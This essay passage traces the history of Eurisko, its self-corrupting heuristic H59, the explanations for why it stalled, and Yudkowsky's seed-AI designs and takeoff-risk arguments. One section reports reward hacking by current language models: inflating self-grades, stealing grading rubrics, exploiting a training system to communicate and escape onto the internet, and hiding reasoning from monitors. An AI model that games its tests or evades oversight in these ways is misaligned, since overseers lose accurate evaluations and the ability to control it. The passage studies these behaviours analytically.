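When Llama wrote summaries in the Selfgrade version, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its outside score stayed at about 0.05, compared with an outside score of about 0.20 in the Control version. Under Selfgrade, the gap between the average self-grade and the average outside score was about 0.92 for summaries but only 0.20 for film reviews, where the right answer is clearer. Mistral also inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got 75 percent of the answers right, so a model can learn to do a task while also learning to inflate its grades.

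The Honest version matters most for the comparison with Eurisko because it corresponds to Lenat's protected code. The model can still write down a grade, but the grade can't affect the reward. The gap on summaries shrank but was still about 0.55. Africa and Ting attribute the remaining gap to ordinary overconfidence, but part of it may come from the outside score, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary and can be low even when the summary is good.

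Like H59, the model did not need a plan. The training algorithm strengthened whatever came before a high reward, much as Eurisko kept whatever had a high Worth. But Africa and Ting deliberately connected the grade to the reward, whereas H59 exploited a connection that Lenat had not noticed. Their experiment shows what happens once such a connection exists, but it is weaker evidence of how readily a model would find one.

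### Language models that game tests

Rogero's report suggests that current models readily find loopholes. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a standard set of programming problems. The auditor judged that the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out in 63 percent of the successful attempts. The evaluation group METR found that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, tried to game another test in about 80 percent of its attempts at the tasks, using various elaborate methods to steal the grading rubric from the testing software.

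These models also differ from H59 in ways that weaken the analogy. In a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman, 72 percent of the reward-hacking episodes included an explicit justification in the model's written reasoning. Other models have written about how to fool the grader, or mentioned an instruction not to cheat and then ignored it. H59 contained no description of Eurisko's scoring system, and no instruction could have influenced it. Whether such reasoning amounts to an intention to cheat is debatable, but any evidence that it does has to come from the models' own behavior, not from H59.

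Telling a model not to cheat has had little effect in some tests. Rogero reproduces figures from METR's 2025 work, in which reward hacking occurred 80 percent of the time with the original instructions, and adding "Please do not cheat" did not change the rate. It fell to 70 percent with "Please do not reward hack" and rose to 95 percent when the instructions asked for only the methods that the task's designer probably intended. These rates are all multiples of five, so each may come from as few as 20 runs. The differences between them may therefore be due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain why the rate was at least 70 percent in all four cases.

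Whether the problem grows with ability is less clear. Cursor found that more capable models generally gamed tests more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. On another benchmark, the exception was Claude models, and on a third, more capable models gamed tests less. Rogero has a stronger case that the methods have become more sophisticated. In 2026, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for over two months during training, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrative control. OpenAI revoked their access and fixed the flaws but continued the training. Within days the models found a new way to communicate through the same system, and soon after, they broke out onto the internet and attacked other companies' computers, apparently to cheat on their tests.

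Anthropic found that learning to game tests also changed how a model behaved elsewhere, greatly increasing deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Lenat reports nothing like this from H59, which did one thing and had no other behavior to change. Anthropic had some success with "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model then learns to exploit the test as a way of following instructions rather than disobeying them. This leaves the test as easy to exploit as before, which is almost the reverse of Lenat's approach.

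Lenat's reasoning about safeguards is more relevant to another current method, in which a second AI reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of cheating. This helps as long as developers don't use the results in training. If they make the monitor part of the reward, models can learn to hide their reasoning and keep cheating.

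## Why Eurisko stopped finding improvements

H59 and the endless loops wasted some of Eurisko's time, but Lenat doesn't blame them for the end of its discoveries. In 1983 he described no such end, and his main paper closes with the program's "recent successful performances" and a plan to concentrate on three-dimensional microchips. The claim that something had "doomed" AM and Eurisko comes from a 1987 article, published three years after he had moved on to Cyc. Later accounts in which Eurisko stops making discoveries, as AM did, tend to follow that article. There is less evidence from the time than these accounts suggest, and it is mainly two results that Lenat reported while he was still optimistic.

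### What Lenat reported in 1983

The clearest case of Eurisko running out of ideas is Traveller, where its separate agenda of tasks shrank until the program merged it back into the one for Games. But the agenda may have shrunk only because the work was nearly done. Eurisko had been searching for fleets under one fixed set of rules, and it found another winning fleet after the organizers changed them. Lenat doesn't say when the run took place, or whether new Traveller tasks turned up later, as he expected them to in a field that goes through lulls.

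Mathematics is better evidence, because Eurisko had clearly not exhausted it. The program started with about 200 mathematical concepts. In about 500 hours it considered another thousand and rated 200 of them interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics and 7 useful kinds of slot. Lenat estimated that it spent half its time repeating AM's results and defining useful objects and operations, a quarter on awful concepts, and a quarter trying to make new heuristics and slots. If that division holds for the whole 500 hours, Eurisko spent about 125 hours trying to make heuristics and slots, or about 11 hours for each valuable heuristic.

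One of the useful heuristics came from multiplication. Multiplying numbers is quick, but the inverse operation, finding every way to factor a number, took Eurisko longer than searching for a faster method would have. The resulting heuristic was that anyone who needs an inverse function even once should usually look for a fast way to compute it. This advice is sensible, but it applies to any subject that has functions. Lenat writes that Eurisko "sadly" devised no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory.

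Some of the new slots also suggest that much of the output was poor. Eurisko needed three of the seven because so many of its new functions were closely related to something trivial: a function that always gives the same answer, one that returns its input unchanged, or the function it had started from. Lenat mentions that Eurisko's "new" concepts in general were often equivalent to old ones.

These results don't show that Eurisko's yield declined. For AM, Lenat gave separate figures for the first 200 concepts and the next 300, and the hit rate fell from 62.5 percent to just under 10. For Eurisko's thousand mathematical concepts he gave only the overall rate, 20 percent, and he counted them by a different standard. The 11 heuristics may have come mostly in the first hundred hours, or they may still have been arriving steadily when he stopped counting. The 1983 paper therefore documents a low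 yield of heuristics in one subject, but the claim that the yield was falling is an inference from AM.

### How AM's hit rate fell

Most explanations of why Eurisko stalled began as explanations of why AM did. In his 1982 paper, Lenat argued that AM stalled because it had moved too far from the concepts its heuristics were written for. In his main 1983 paper, he put more weight on the length of AM's definitions.

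AM looked for new concepts by editing short Lisp definitions, without knowing in advance what a good concept would look like. Lenat points out that such a search depends on useful concepts being short expressions in the language, because a program will then come across them often, even if it knows little about the subject.

This advantage disappears quickly as definitions get longer. Suppose that a definition is a chain of functions, each chosen from a set of 30. There are 27,000 chains of three functions, so a program could try them all. There are about 656 billion chains of eight. Unless the number of good definitions grows as fast as the number of chains, which is unlikely, a program that edits more or less blindly will find them less and less often.

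AM built new concepts out of earlier ones, so its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page. The same editing operations now changed one small piece of a large structure, and the results were rarely worthwhile.

On this account, AM's early success needs explaining at least as much as its later failure. Lenat calls the success "more like a fluke". He also discounts the discovery of arithmetic, because AM started with the concept of a bag, a collection that can contain the same item more than once. Bags are the natural way to represent the numbers that go into a sum. AM's notation and initial concepts therefore gave it a head start, and its hit rate may have fallen partly because it had used up that advantage.

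### Too few heuristics

Lenat originally thought that AM ran short of heuristics, and he built Eurisko to try to fix this. The same explanation can apply to Eurisko, since its heuristics for making heuristics were also written with particular material in mind and might also run out.

Eurisko's own records give this some support. Its heuristics formed a hierarchy. A handful of very general methods were at the top, such as generating candidates and testing them, or making small changes and keeping the improvements. Many hundreds of rules at the bottom mentioned particular things, such as perfect numbers or the nuclear dampers on Traveller ships. Lenat reports that few of the general methods ever produced a useful result, and that their Worth was therefore fairly low. He found it more efficient to write a specific heuristic for a new situation than to let the program follow a very general one.

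A program with these rules would struggle in any unfamiliar area, because its specific heuristics wouldn't apply and its general ones would accomplish little. It would have to produce new specific heuristics quickly, and in mathematics Eurisko produced no powerful ones.

Running out of heuristics only partly explains why Eurisko stopped making discoveries. Eurisko was built to create heuristics, so we still need to know why it created so few good ones.

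### A representation that no longer fitted

By 1983 Lenat thought that AM had needed at least one of four things: new editing operations, new heuristics, new slots that would make its definitions short again, or a good way of working with a human expert. He judged the last two "the most powerful and plausible". He had built Eurisko to find new heuristics, so he was now ranking his original purpose below two other remedies, one of which, by his own account, he hadn't considered until 1979.

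Lenat and Brown used the relation between a concept's form and its content to explain both why AM worked at all and why its method transferred so badly to heuristics. *Doug Lenat* (2023), a blog post, reprints a passage in which they discuss the difficulty of getting knowledge into large AI programs. Most researchers were working on better tools for people to enter it. Lenat and Brown thought that finding a suitable representation as the work proceeded was just as serious a problem, especially for programs that form theories. They were trying to get Eurisko to extend its own vocabulary of slots as it moved into new subjects.

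The best evidence for this diagnosis is that the old editing operations began to produce good heuristics after the code per slot was cut from 60 lines to 3. This is close to a controlled comparison, although Lenat was improving other parts of the program over the same years. Lenat also predicted from this diagnosis that Eurisko would end up "thrashing", working hard and getting nowhere, unless its set of slots kept growing. Eurisko did create slots, but he published nothing to show whether it created them fast enough.

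Haase arrived at a related explanation by rebuilding parts of AM and Eurisko. He thinks of discovery as a cycle in which a program forms concepts and then uses them to form more. If it has 100 concepts and one way of combining two at a time, there are at most 10,000 results, which is a small number for a computer. If the program can feed the results back in, the number of possible concepts grows exponentially with each round. But if the results are in a form its own rules can't process, it gets stuck at that level.

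Haase's example is AM's CANONIZE rule, which could do nothing further with the "numbers" it had made. He believes that rules like this contributed significantly to AM's failure, but he gives no example from Eurisko. Eurisko stored heuristics and concepts in the same kind of unit, which should have helped to keep the cycle going. However, a shared format doesn't guarantee that an existing rule can do anything useful with a new unit.

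The representation argument is hard to apply to Eurisko's mathematics because two of Lenat's remarks seem to conflict. He suggests that the lack of powerful heuristics there might be due to the "rigid, traditional way" he had organized the program's mathematical knowledge. A few pages later, he advises against studying discovery in well-developed fields because their representations are already adequate, which makes facts and heuristics misleadingly easy to find. Both remarks could be true if they apply to different parts of the notation, but he doesn't say which parts he means.

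He also suggests that great minds had left little in elementary mathematics for a program to find by shallow methods. This would explain why Eurisko found nothing new to mathematicians. It explains the missing heuristics less well, because Eurisko could have rediscovered old ones, as AM rediscovered prime numbers.

### Too little knowledge

Lenat offered his next diagnosis after he had started Cyc. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) names Eurisko among the projects that had convinced them that learning programs have difficulty "scaling up" without a large base of real-world knowledge. They argue that people learn mostly by noticing that a new thing resembles something they already know and recording the differences. It follows that the more a person or program knows, the more it can learn.

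Their example shows how this could help with heuristics in particular. Suppose a program has noticed some similarities between medicine and warfare: bacteria correspond to enemy soldiers, infection to invasion, and drugs to weapons. It also has a warfare rule about sending infiltrators to undermine the enemy from within, but no corresponding medical rule. The program could propose one, using the correspondences it already has to fill in most of the details. A heuristic made this way is based on a rule that already works in another subject, whereas Eurisko's edits often produced rules that didn't work in any subject. But the method needs a large stock of rules from other subjects to copy.

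In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) suggest that AM and Eurisko probably had enough methods but started with too little knowledge. They compare the programs to a campfire that goes out because it is too small, and too far from the nearest trees, to start a major blaze. They call the principle a "Catch 22": a program that starts with little knowledge can't be expected to learn a lot quickly. They also graph the rate of discovery against the amount known. The curve gets steeper as knowledge increases, but they place every program written by then, including Eurisko, at the far left, where it is nearly flat.

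The graph contains no measurements. Their firmest evidence that knowledge matters comes from Dendral, a program that worked out the structures of molecules. For one chemical formula, C₂₀H₄₃N, they list how many candidate structures remained as the program received more information:

| Knowledge added | Structures left to consider |
|---|---:|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| Valences (how many bonds each atom forms) | 14,715,814 |
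| Rules of thumb for mass spectrometry | 1,284,792 |
| Basic principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for interpreting magnetic resonance data | 1 |

These figures show how much knowledge can reduce search, but they don't obviously support the diagnosis of Eurisko. The first four kinds of knowledge together reduced the 43 million candidates only about 40-fold. The rules for magnetic resonance data, which are very narrow specialist knowledge, then cut the remaining million structures to one. But Lenat and Feigenbaum say Eurisko needed a massive share of "consensus reality", meaning the things everyone knows, such as that water flows downhill. They admit that the evidence for the value of broad knowledge is weaker than for specialist knowledge.

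Facts about water also seem unlikely to have helped Eurisko with number theory. And Lenat had counted its lack of common sense as an advantage in Traveller.

Other parts of Eurisko's record fit the diagnosis better. Eurisko tried to learn about its users, for example by guessing that a newcomer who typed a certain command during startup was impatient and familiar with other computers. It learned only a little, which didn't surprise Lenat, since it had very few heuristics about psychology or society. He attributed its failures to improve its own control code to a similarly poor knowledge of programming and learning. In both cases the missing knowledge was about the task at hand, though a program would certainly need some common sense to understand its users.

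The Cyc project followed from the conclusion that a program needs to know a great deal before it can learn well and can't learn its way to that point, so people have to type the knowledge in. Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed doing this for about a decade, then having the program learn by reading, and finally having it make discoveries once it had caught up with what people already knew. They expected the first stage to need fewer than a million frames (records much like Eurisko's units), about 200 person-years and $50 million. Lenat (1995) recalls that he and Mary Shepherd began in 1984 "knowing we had little chance of success", because they saw no alternative. Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, puts the eventual total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and judges that the project failed, because the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came.

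### Too little computing power

Eurisko ran on personal computers of the early 1980s. Lenat and Feigenbaum write that they had expected processor time to be its ultimate limit, and had hoped the limit would be the need to learn new representations, but it turned out to be neither.

Eurisko ran for thousands of hours, but the published figures conflict. In 1983 Lenat put the fleet designs at over a thousand hours and the microchip work at ten times as much, which implies more than 10,000 hours for those two subjects alone. The 1987 article says that Eurisko ran for "several thousand" hours across all its subjects. The earlier figure may add up the hours of several machines running at once, or one of the two figures may be inaccurate.

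A shortage of computing power would slow discoveries, but it wouldn't by itself make them a smaller share of the program's output, as happened in AM. The H13 experiment also suggests that computing power wasn't the only limit. Eurisko's new rules made the second search much faster, but it found no more useful variants than the first.

Even so, limited computing power may have been part of the problem. Lenat says that interesting microchip devices turned up about once in 500 plausible candidates, and that if the figure had been one in a billion, the task would have been unsuitable "in the 1980s". So he accepted that machine speed determined which subjects were worth trying. Heuristics also take about ten times as much computing to test as ordinary concepts, and good ones may be rarer. If powerful heuristics for number theory existed but turned up only once in a million attempts, Eurisko would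 have appeared to stall even though more computing time could have found them.

A lack of computing power is the easiest explanation to test today. The recovered program could run for the equivalent of centuries of 1981 machine time. If it still produced only trivial functions and endless loops, that would be much stronger evidence against this explanation than Lenat's word.

### A simulator that returns only what went into it

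A discovery program needs a way to test its ideas. Eurisko mostly used simulations, or subjects like mathematics in which the computer can work out the answer. Lenat warns that a program tested in a simulation can discover only what is true there. With a simulator built on Newton's physics, it may rediscover Newton's laws or Lagrange's equivalent formulation of them. However many experiments it runs, it will never discover relativity, because the simulator doesn't include it.

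This explanation fits what happened in Traveller well. Eurisko could learn only about the rules that Lenat had typed in, so further battles were eventually bound to teach it little. New rules gave it new things to find. But a program limited to what went into it can still find a great deal. Traveller's designers wrote the rules without realizing that they allowed a lifeboat nobody could hit.

The argument works less well for mathematics. Everything in number theory follows from a few definitions, yet mathematicians are still making discoveries in it after more than two thousand years. Eurisko's 200 interesting concepts can hardly have exhausted the subject, so something other than a lack of things to discover held it back there.

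### Which explanations the evidence can separate

For AM, the first two diagnoses are almost impossible to tell apart. As AM built concepts on top of concepts, it got further from the ones its heuristics were written for, and its definitions got longer at the same time, so either change could have lowered the hit rate. Separating them would require changing one at a time, which Lenat did once. He added a heuristic by hand and left the definitions alone, and the share of useful concepts hardly changed. That slightly favors the representation diagnosis, but he added only one heuristic. He reports no run in which AM's later concepts were rewritten as short definitions and the heuristics were left as they were. Dietterich's complaint about the lack of follow-up studies on AM applies to Eurisko too.

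Eurisko stored its heuristics in the same kinds of slots for every subject, and it had equally little knowledge of the wider world whether it was working on Traveller fleets or on numbers. Yet Lenat reports useful new heuristics specific to Traveller and microchips, and no powerful ones for mathematics. A general fault, such as the format of the heuristics or a lack of common sense, can't explain that difference on its own. The cause must lie at least partly in the subjects, or in how Lenat had prepared them for the program.

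The knowledge diagnosis is the hardest to test because it is so broad. Lenat and Feigenbaum define knowledge to include representations, methods and heuristics as well as facts, so the two earlier diagnoses are special cases of the third, and almost any failure would confirm it. The narrower claim, that Eurisko needed common sense, is a real alternative. But the article that makes it reports no experiment in which anyone gave Eurisko more general knowledge and measured what it found, even though the article urges researchers to settle such questions by running programs. The disappointing result of Cyc doesn't settle the question either. It suggests that a large store of common sense isn't enough to start a program learning by itself, but Eurisko might still have needed one.

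Another possibility is that Eurisko was still finding improvements when Lenat stopped working on it. It relied on him to get it out of loops and remove bad heuristics, so it would have stopped making progress without him, even if there was more it could have found. The 1987 article describes Eurisko in the past tense and mentions no later runs.

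## What designers of self-improving AI took from Eurisko around 2000

The people planning self-improving AI in the late 1990s had firm opinions about why Eurisko stalled, but they had seen very little of this evidence. Yudkowsky explained the program's failure to the Extropians list three months before he obtained Lenat's 1982 article in December 1999. When he got the article, he hoped to find basic ideas in Eurisko's architecture that the secondhand accounts had left out.

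Other readers knew less about Eurisko. Fehlinger, who wrote to the list about the importance Yudkowsky gave it, admitted that he had read neither of the popular books thought to be Yudkowsky's source. The papers were still hard to get ten years later. The programmer who started *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a discussion on LessWrong, lived in Russia and couldn't find the main 1983 paper online. Another reader then posted Lenat's papers, but after half an hour of reading them the programmer still couldn't tell what Eurisko's main loop looked like.

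### The diagnosis of September 1999

Yudkowsky gave his explanation in a message about a different program, one by Mike Perry that was supposed to improve itself but never took off. Yudkowsky knew it from a short description by Hal Finney, another member of the list, and called it Docpat, from "doctor-patient". The name suggests that one program, the doctor, improved another, the patient. Yudkowsky thought Docpat was less sophisticated than Eurisko but had failed for the same reason.

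In his view, such a program starts with a limited set of heuristics, which apply to a limited set of problems and can make only a limited set of improvements. Once the program has made those improvements, its new heuristics may work faster, but they "can't improve in qualitatively new ways".

Yudkowsky contrasted a seed AI with a self-optimizing compiler. A compiler translates a program into machine code, and an optimizing compiler makes that code run faster. If an optimizing compiler compiles its own source code, the result is a faster compiler that applies the same optimizations. Compiling the source again produces the same machine code, so the improvement ends after one round. He thought such compilers were "cool" but a long way from seed AI. His timeline in *The Plan to Singularity* put the self-optimizing compiler ninth and "Transcendence" fourteenth.

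Lenat's experiment with H13 fits this diagnosis well, although Yudkowsky had probably not read about it yet. The rules Eurisko wrote made its next search faster but no more fruitful.

Eurisko's new slots are harder to reconcile with Yudkowsky's explanation of the stall, because they were arguably improvements of a new kind. He would have to add that they were too few or too small to lead to further improvements. That may be true, but he doesn't mention slots, and someone relying on popular accounts might not have known about them.

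### Circularity, scalability and generality

Yudkowsky named circularity, scalability and generality as three of the most important aspects of the problem. Circularity was a fault in both programs, which also needed to be more scalable and more general.

He used "circularity" to mean that the thing being optimized was too similar to the thing doing the optimizing, and that both were too simple. For example, applying H13, a narrowing rule, to itself only produced more narrowing rules. H13 contained nothing that could have identified the need for a different kind of rule.

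Yudkowsky's remedy was a design he called Elisson. It would have many "domdules", short for domain modules, each specialized for one subject or kind of thinking. The whole system would improve one domdule at a time. Because a domdule operates very differently from the whole system, the system would have abilities that the domdule it was improving lacked. He claimed only that this "partially addresses" the problem. Each improved domdule would still have to make the whole system better at improving the next one, or the process would stop as it had in Eurisko.

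Yudkowsky's example of scalability was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A faster chess computer can look further ahead, so it may find a sacrifice that pays off several moves later, which a slower machine would have rejected as a blunder. Yudkowsky saw this as a change in the kind of thinking. More speed would only have given Docpat "the same results faster".

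He didn't say directly whether Eurisko was scalable, but Lenat's figures suggest that its scalability depended on the subject. In microchip design, where a small but usable share of candidates proved interesting, doubling the speed should have roughly doubled the number of discoveries, a useful gain but only in discoveries of the same kind. AM's search through longer and longer definitions looks more like chess, since the possibilities multiply at each step in both. But looking another move ahead usually improves a chess program's choice, while most of AM's longer definitions were worthless.

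Yudkowsky thought Eurisko's heuristics were not general enough. People use the same intuitions about causes, similarity and goals in both mathematics and car repair. He believed this ability requires a great deal of special-purpose machinery, with enough separate intuitions to find an analogy for the parts or behavior of almost any process a computer could carry out.

Eurisko had simple rules that applied to everything, but by Lenat's account they seldom produced anything useful. Yudkowsky and Lenat therefore agreed that a program needs a lot of content before it can think generally. Lenat had concluded that the missing content was knowledge, and had people type it in, while Yudkowsky wanted programmers to build the content into the architecture.

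### What the design documents would have added

Much of this was already in Yudkowsky's first design document. In *SITE*, Yudkowsky (1998) announced a half-finished draft of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, which he also called "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps". He said Max More, a prominent extropian, had prompted it by disputing that human-level AI would lead to AI beyond the human level. The draft's contents include domdules, a world-model to connect them, "self-awareness and will", and goals. Eurisko, by contrast, stored every subject in the same kind of unit, and its closest equivalent to a goal was Worth.

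In the same year's debate on the list, Yudkowsky guessed, "like Lenat with EURISKO", that the key to continued improvement was adding new domains, and that the ability needed for this was "architecture". Lenat had added Eurisko's domains himself. A program that could build its own domdule for a new subject would not need a person to add it.

Yudkowsky (2000) announced version 2.0a of *Coding a Transhuman AI* in May, in another message headed *SITE*, with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived". In *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, he wrote on the Foresight Institute's website that the paper covered how to build a general intelligence and the issues specific to an AI that rewrites its own code. Self-modification had thus become one part of a larger design, whereas in Eurisko it was meant to be the main source of progress.

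The most direct answer to Eurisko's failures was the "codic cortex", a sense for computer code. In *What is a codic cortex?*, Yudkowsky (2000) described it as an exact analogue of the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes what the eyes see. It would notice simple features of code first, then larger patterns made of these, and finally high-level patterns. It would leave the work of turning goals into designs to higher-level thought. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he compared human programmers, who have no such sense, to a blind painter.

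A codic cortex might have helped Eurisko detect, before it deleted part of a Lisp test, that the rest of the test depended on that part. Lenat's slots served some of the same purpose, but he had to sort the code into them by hand. Lenat also thought that Eurisko had too little knowledge of programming, so he and Yudkowsky seem to have identified the same weakness.

*General Intelligence and Seed AI* followed in 2001. As Yudkowsky summarizes it in *Creating Friendly AI*, intelligence is a sequence of thoughts, thoughts are structures of concepts, and concepts come from experience in sensory modalities such as vision or the codic cortex. Programmers would write only the modalities directly in code, so the AI could revise a concept through further experience without changing its program. In Eurisko, changing a heuristic usually meant changing Lisp code, which risked introducing a bug.

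*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) arranges these ideas into five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Yudkowsky describes intelligence as a "supersystem" of interdependent parts and blames AI's past failures on "physics envy", the hope of explaining intelligence with a single simple principle, as physicists explain many phenomena with one equation.

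He thought Lenat's results were controversial and perhaps mildly exaggerated, but "significant and unprecedented". He complained that other researchers had treated Eurisko as a failed hypothesis about the essence of intelligence, when they could have reused its self-modifying heuristics as one tool among many, for example to tune the settings of other programs. Even Cyc apparently didn't use them. He guessed that the heuristics were rarely reused because the source code was not open and the design was too complex to build in an afternoon. Haase's discovery program had copied much of Eurisko's design, but few other programs had.

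Yudkowsky also seems to have changed his mind about how general Eurisko was, or at least changed what he compared it with. In 1999 he faulted its heuristics for lack of generality. In 2002 he thought they were probably at least as general as neural networks or evolutionary algorithms. He then distinguished general intelligence from genericity, his term for being usable on many problems. Eurisko had a good deal of genericity.

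An argument about evolution in the same paper helps explain what he thought a supersystem could do that Eurisko couldn't. Natural selection keeps a new part only if it is useful immediately. If an eye needs five parts, and each occurs independently in 20 percent of a population, only one individual in 3,125 will have all five. A human designer can plan all the parts and add them together. Eurisko was closer to evolution, because it mostly changed one piece of a heuristic and kept the result if it did well. If a major improvement required five changes that were useless separately, Eurisko would hardly ever have found it.

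### Eurisko as the first product

In an earlier plan, *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky defined promising performance as doing at least one thing that no human has done, because that creates a chance of profit. By this standard, Eurisko had been promising in areas from games to chip design. He expected his own design to match or exceed it, and thought matching it "should be enough for the first stages".

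Volunteers would develop the core of the AI as open-source software, like the Linux operating system. Companies would use it at first to find bugs and reduce the cost of writing programs. If the AI could also learn heuristics, every company running it would contribute computing power to improvements that the others could share. Yudkowsky wanted a seed AI by 2010, or preferably 2005, because he feared that someone would develop destructive nanotechnology first.

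This plan depended on an optimistic reading of Eurisko, which had relied on regular help from Lenat and other experts. An ordinary company would have needed similar help before the program earned anything. After the Singularity Institute opened, Yudkowsky marked much of the plan as obsolete. He now thought a small private team could build a seed AI in three stages, without creating an industry first.

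### Other readers

Yudkowsky wrote far more about Eurisko than anyone else in this group, so his views can easily be mistaken for everyone's. Miller and Drexler had drawn a different lesson in 1988, that a program like Eurisko needs a currency its heuristics can't forge. In the 1998 exchange with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson preferred the lesson Lenat himself had drawn. Ben Goertzel, the chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind, called *Creating Friendly AI* the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years, and he co-edited the book for which Yudkowsky wrote his 2002 paper. This shows that people building AI took Yudkowsky's work seriously, but it doesn't show what Goertzel thought of Eurisko.

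Academic researchers were less impressed by the designs. *Making HAL Your Pal* (McCullagh, 2001), a Wired News story, quotes one well-known researcher who dismissed *Creating Friendly AI* as "Worthless speculation" and asked to hear back when there was running code. *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines* (McCullagh and Yudkowsky, 2001) includes part of Yudkowsky's response, in which he agreed that the institute had no code but said it was begging for the money to start writing some, and that donors needed to see the ideas first.

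This is a reasonable defense of publishing designs, but his account of what Eurisko lacked was still untested, whereas Lenat had at least put his ideas into a program that could fail. Neural networks, which Yudkowsky listed among the tools that could not replace a supersystem, later became the basis of today's general-purpose AI. That counts against his view that programmers would have to design the parts of a general intelligence themselves, though it doesn't show whether a codic cortex would have helped Eurisko.

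### The risk of switching it on

Yudkowsky used Eurisko as a model, but he also saw it as a danger that nobody had noticed. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he wrote that Lenat took a "real (albeit tiny) risk" when he first switched the program on. No system of its kind had existed before. Yudkowsky conceded that a hard takeoff on the computers of the time now seemed absurd, but argued that nobody had known this then.

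Yudkowsky compared Eurisko to the first atomic bomb. Before the Trinity test in 1945, some Manhattan Project physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Yudkowsky gives the supposed probability as three in a million. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculations against it in a 1946 paper. As far as Yudkowsky knew, no one had ever considered Eurisko a risk, and he found this disturbing. "The sole safeguard was the impossibility of a hard takeoff," he wrote, since nothing in the program would have made a takeoff friendly.

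The practical lesson was to add safety features early. Yudkowsky argued that the point at which a hard takeoff becomes possible depends only on available computing power and how well the AI rewrites its own code, not on how much safety work its programmers have done. Computers also keep getting faster, so the longer AI takes to develop, the less intelligent a program will need to be to take off. He therefore advised commercial projects that might reach this point to build each safety structure one stage before they needed it.

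If an AI became capable of a takeoff too soon, he wanted its programmers to ask it to hold off while they caught up. He called this a "controlled ascent" and said he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" during one. The request would work only if the AI already shared its programmers' aims, and Eurisko could not have understood it.

Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told McCullagh that he was not concerned. He said that making a system reasonably intelligent was so difficult that making it friendly would be easy by comparison. His answer doesn't address the case Yudkowsky had in mind, in which a program becomes intelligent before anyone has started working on making it friendly.

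### Where the 5 percent figure comes from

Later discussions often say Yudkowsky claimed there was a 5 percent chance of a hard takeoff when Lenat first ran Eurisko. The figure goes back at least to McCullagh's story of April 19, 2001. McCullagh wrote that when a researcher "booted up a program he hoped would be AI-like", Yudkowsky believed there was a 5 percent chance that the Singularity was about to happen. McCullagh did not name the researcher or the program.

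McCullagh's sentence most likely refers to Eurisko. Yudkowsky had released a version of *Creating Friendly AI* the day before, and the finished text discusses the moment when Lenat switched Eurisko on. Yudkowsky was a small child when Lenat first got the program working, although McCullagh's sentence makes it sound as if he held this belief at the time. If the sentence is about Eurisko, the 5 percent must be a later judgment of how worried a careful person should have been.

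The 5 percent figure is also hard to reconcile with *Creating Friendly AI*, which gives no percentage for Eurisko and calls the risk tiny. It is more than 16,000 times the three-in-a-million chance that Yudkowsky quotes for igniting the atmosphere. He may have revised his estimate, or McCullagh may have misunderstood him. Yudkowsky responded on the day the story appeared. In the published part of his response, he complains that the story has too much about him and too little about Friendly AI, but he doesn't dispute the 5 percent. McCullagh chose the extracts, so the lack of an objection is only weak evidence that the figure was right.

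Some later readers have objected that 5 percent was still far too high. Eurisko ran on very slow computers, and its heuristics could change only a limited part of the program. Cyc had much more computing power and decades of further work, and it never came close to a takeoff.

Others reply that this is hindsight. On this view, people can now work out why Eurisko could not take off, but nobody had done so when Lenat first ran it, so 5 percent was not obviously unreasonable. Similarly, someone who understands the principle of an atomic bomb but doesn't know how much uranium it needs could reasonably assign a substantial probability to an explosion when two lumps come together, even though someone who had done the calculation would put it near zero or near one.

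The reply is right that a safe outcome doesn't prove that the risk was small. But Lenat knew more than the person with the uranium. He had watched AM slow down, and his first attempts to let heuristics modify each other had produced terrible results for years. He also knew how slowly the program worked. One of his printed heuristics took an average of 9.4 seconds to run, so Eurisko could have run it about 4,600 times in a 12-hour night. To take off overnight, a program that began with such poor edits would have had to become vastly more intelligent in a few thousand steps. This doesn't rule out a takeoff, since the steps might have become faster, but it suggests a probability well below 5 percent. Yudkowsky wished someone had made this kind of rough calculation beforehand.

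### A road away from Friendly AI

In 1999 Yudkowsky asked the list for an electronic copy of Eurisko's source code. In *The Plan to Singularity* he wrote that if the code were available, a thousand programmers would be playing with it. By 2009 he was glad it had never been released. When the programmer who started *Let’s reimplement EURISKO!* proposed an open-source version, Yudkowsky answered that this approach led only to artificial general intelligence, not to Friendly AI. He doubted that reimplementing the program would benefit humanity.

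Yudkowsky gave his reasons in a later comment. He argued that a Friendly AI has to modify itself precisely, so that it can be confident its goals will survive each change. This requires a precise theory of the intelligence making the change, something like probability theory and decision theory but more powerful. Eurisko instead modified itself by "throwing together whatever works". Yudkowsky said this approach would lead to "shattered planets" if someone followed it far enough, though Eurisko was only a first step.

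Eurisko's history illustrates that trial and error works when the rest of the program can detect a mistake and undo it, as it did with H12′, but fails when the mistake is in the control code or, as with H59, corrupts the scores. Lenat could step in each time it failed, but the method would be much more dangerous in a program that its designers could no longer correct.

Many people in the discussion thought Yudkowsky was worrying too early. One cited a 2005 paper by leading researchers, which used a simulated monkey in a five-by-five playroom as its test, and argued that such a system was not about to take over the world. Another replied that human brains are very similar to those of great apes, yet humans are far more effective, so a modest change to a program might also have a large effect. This was a reason not to assume AI was safe because the programs of the time were weak, but it gave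 no reason to think Eurisko was close to such a change.

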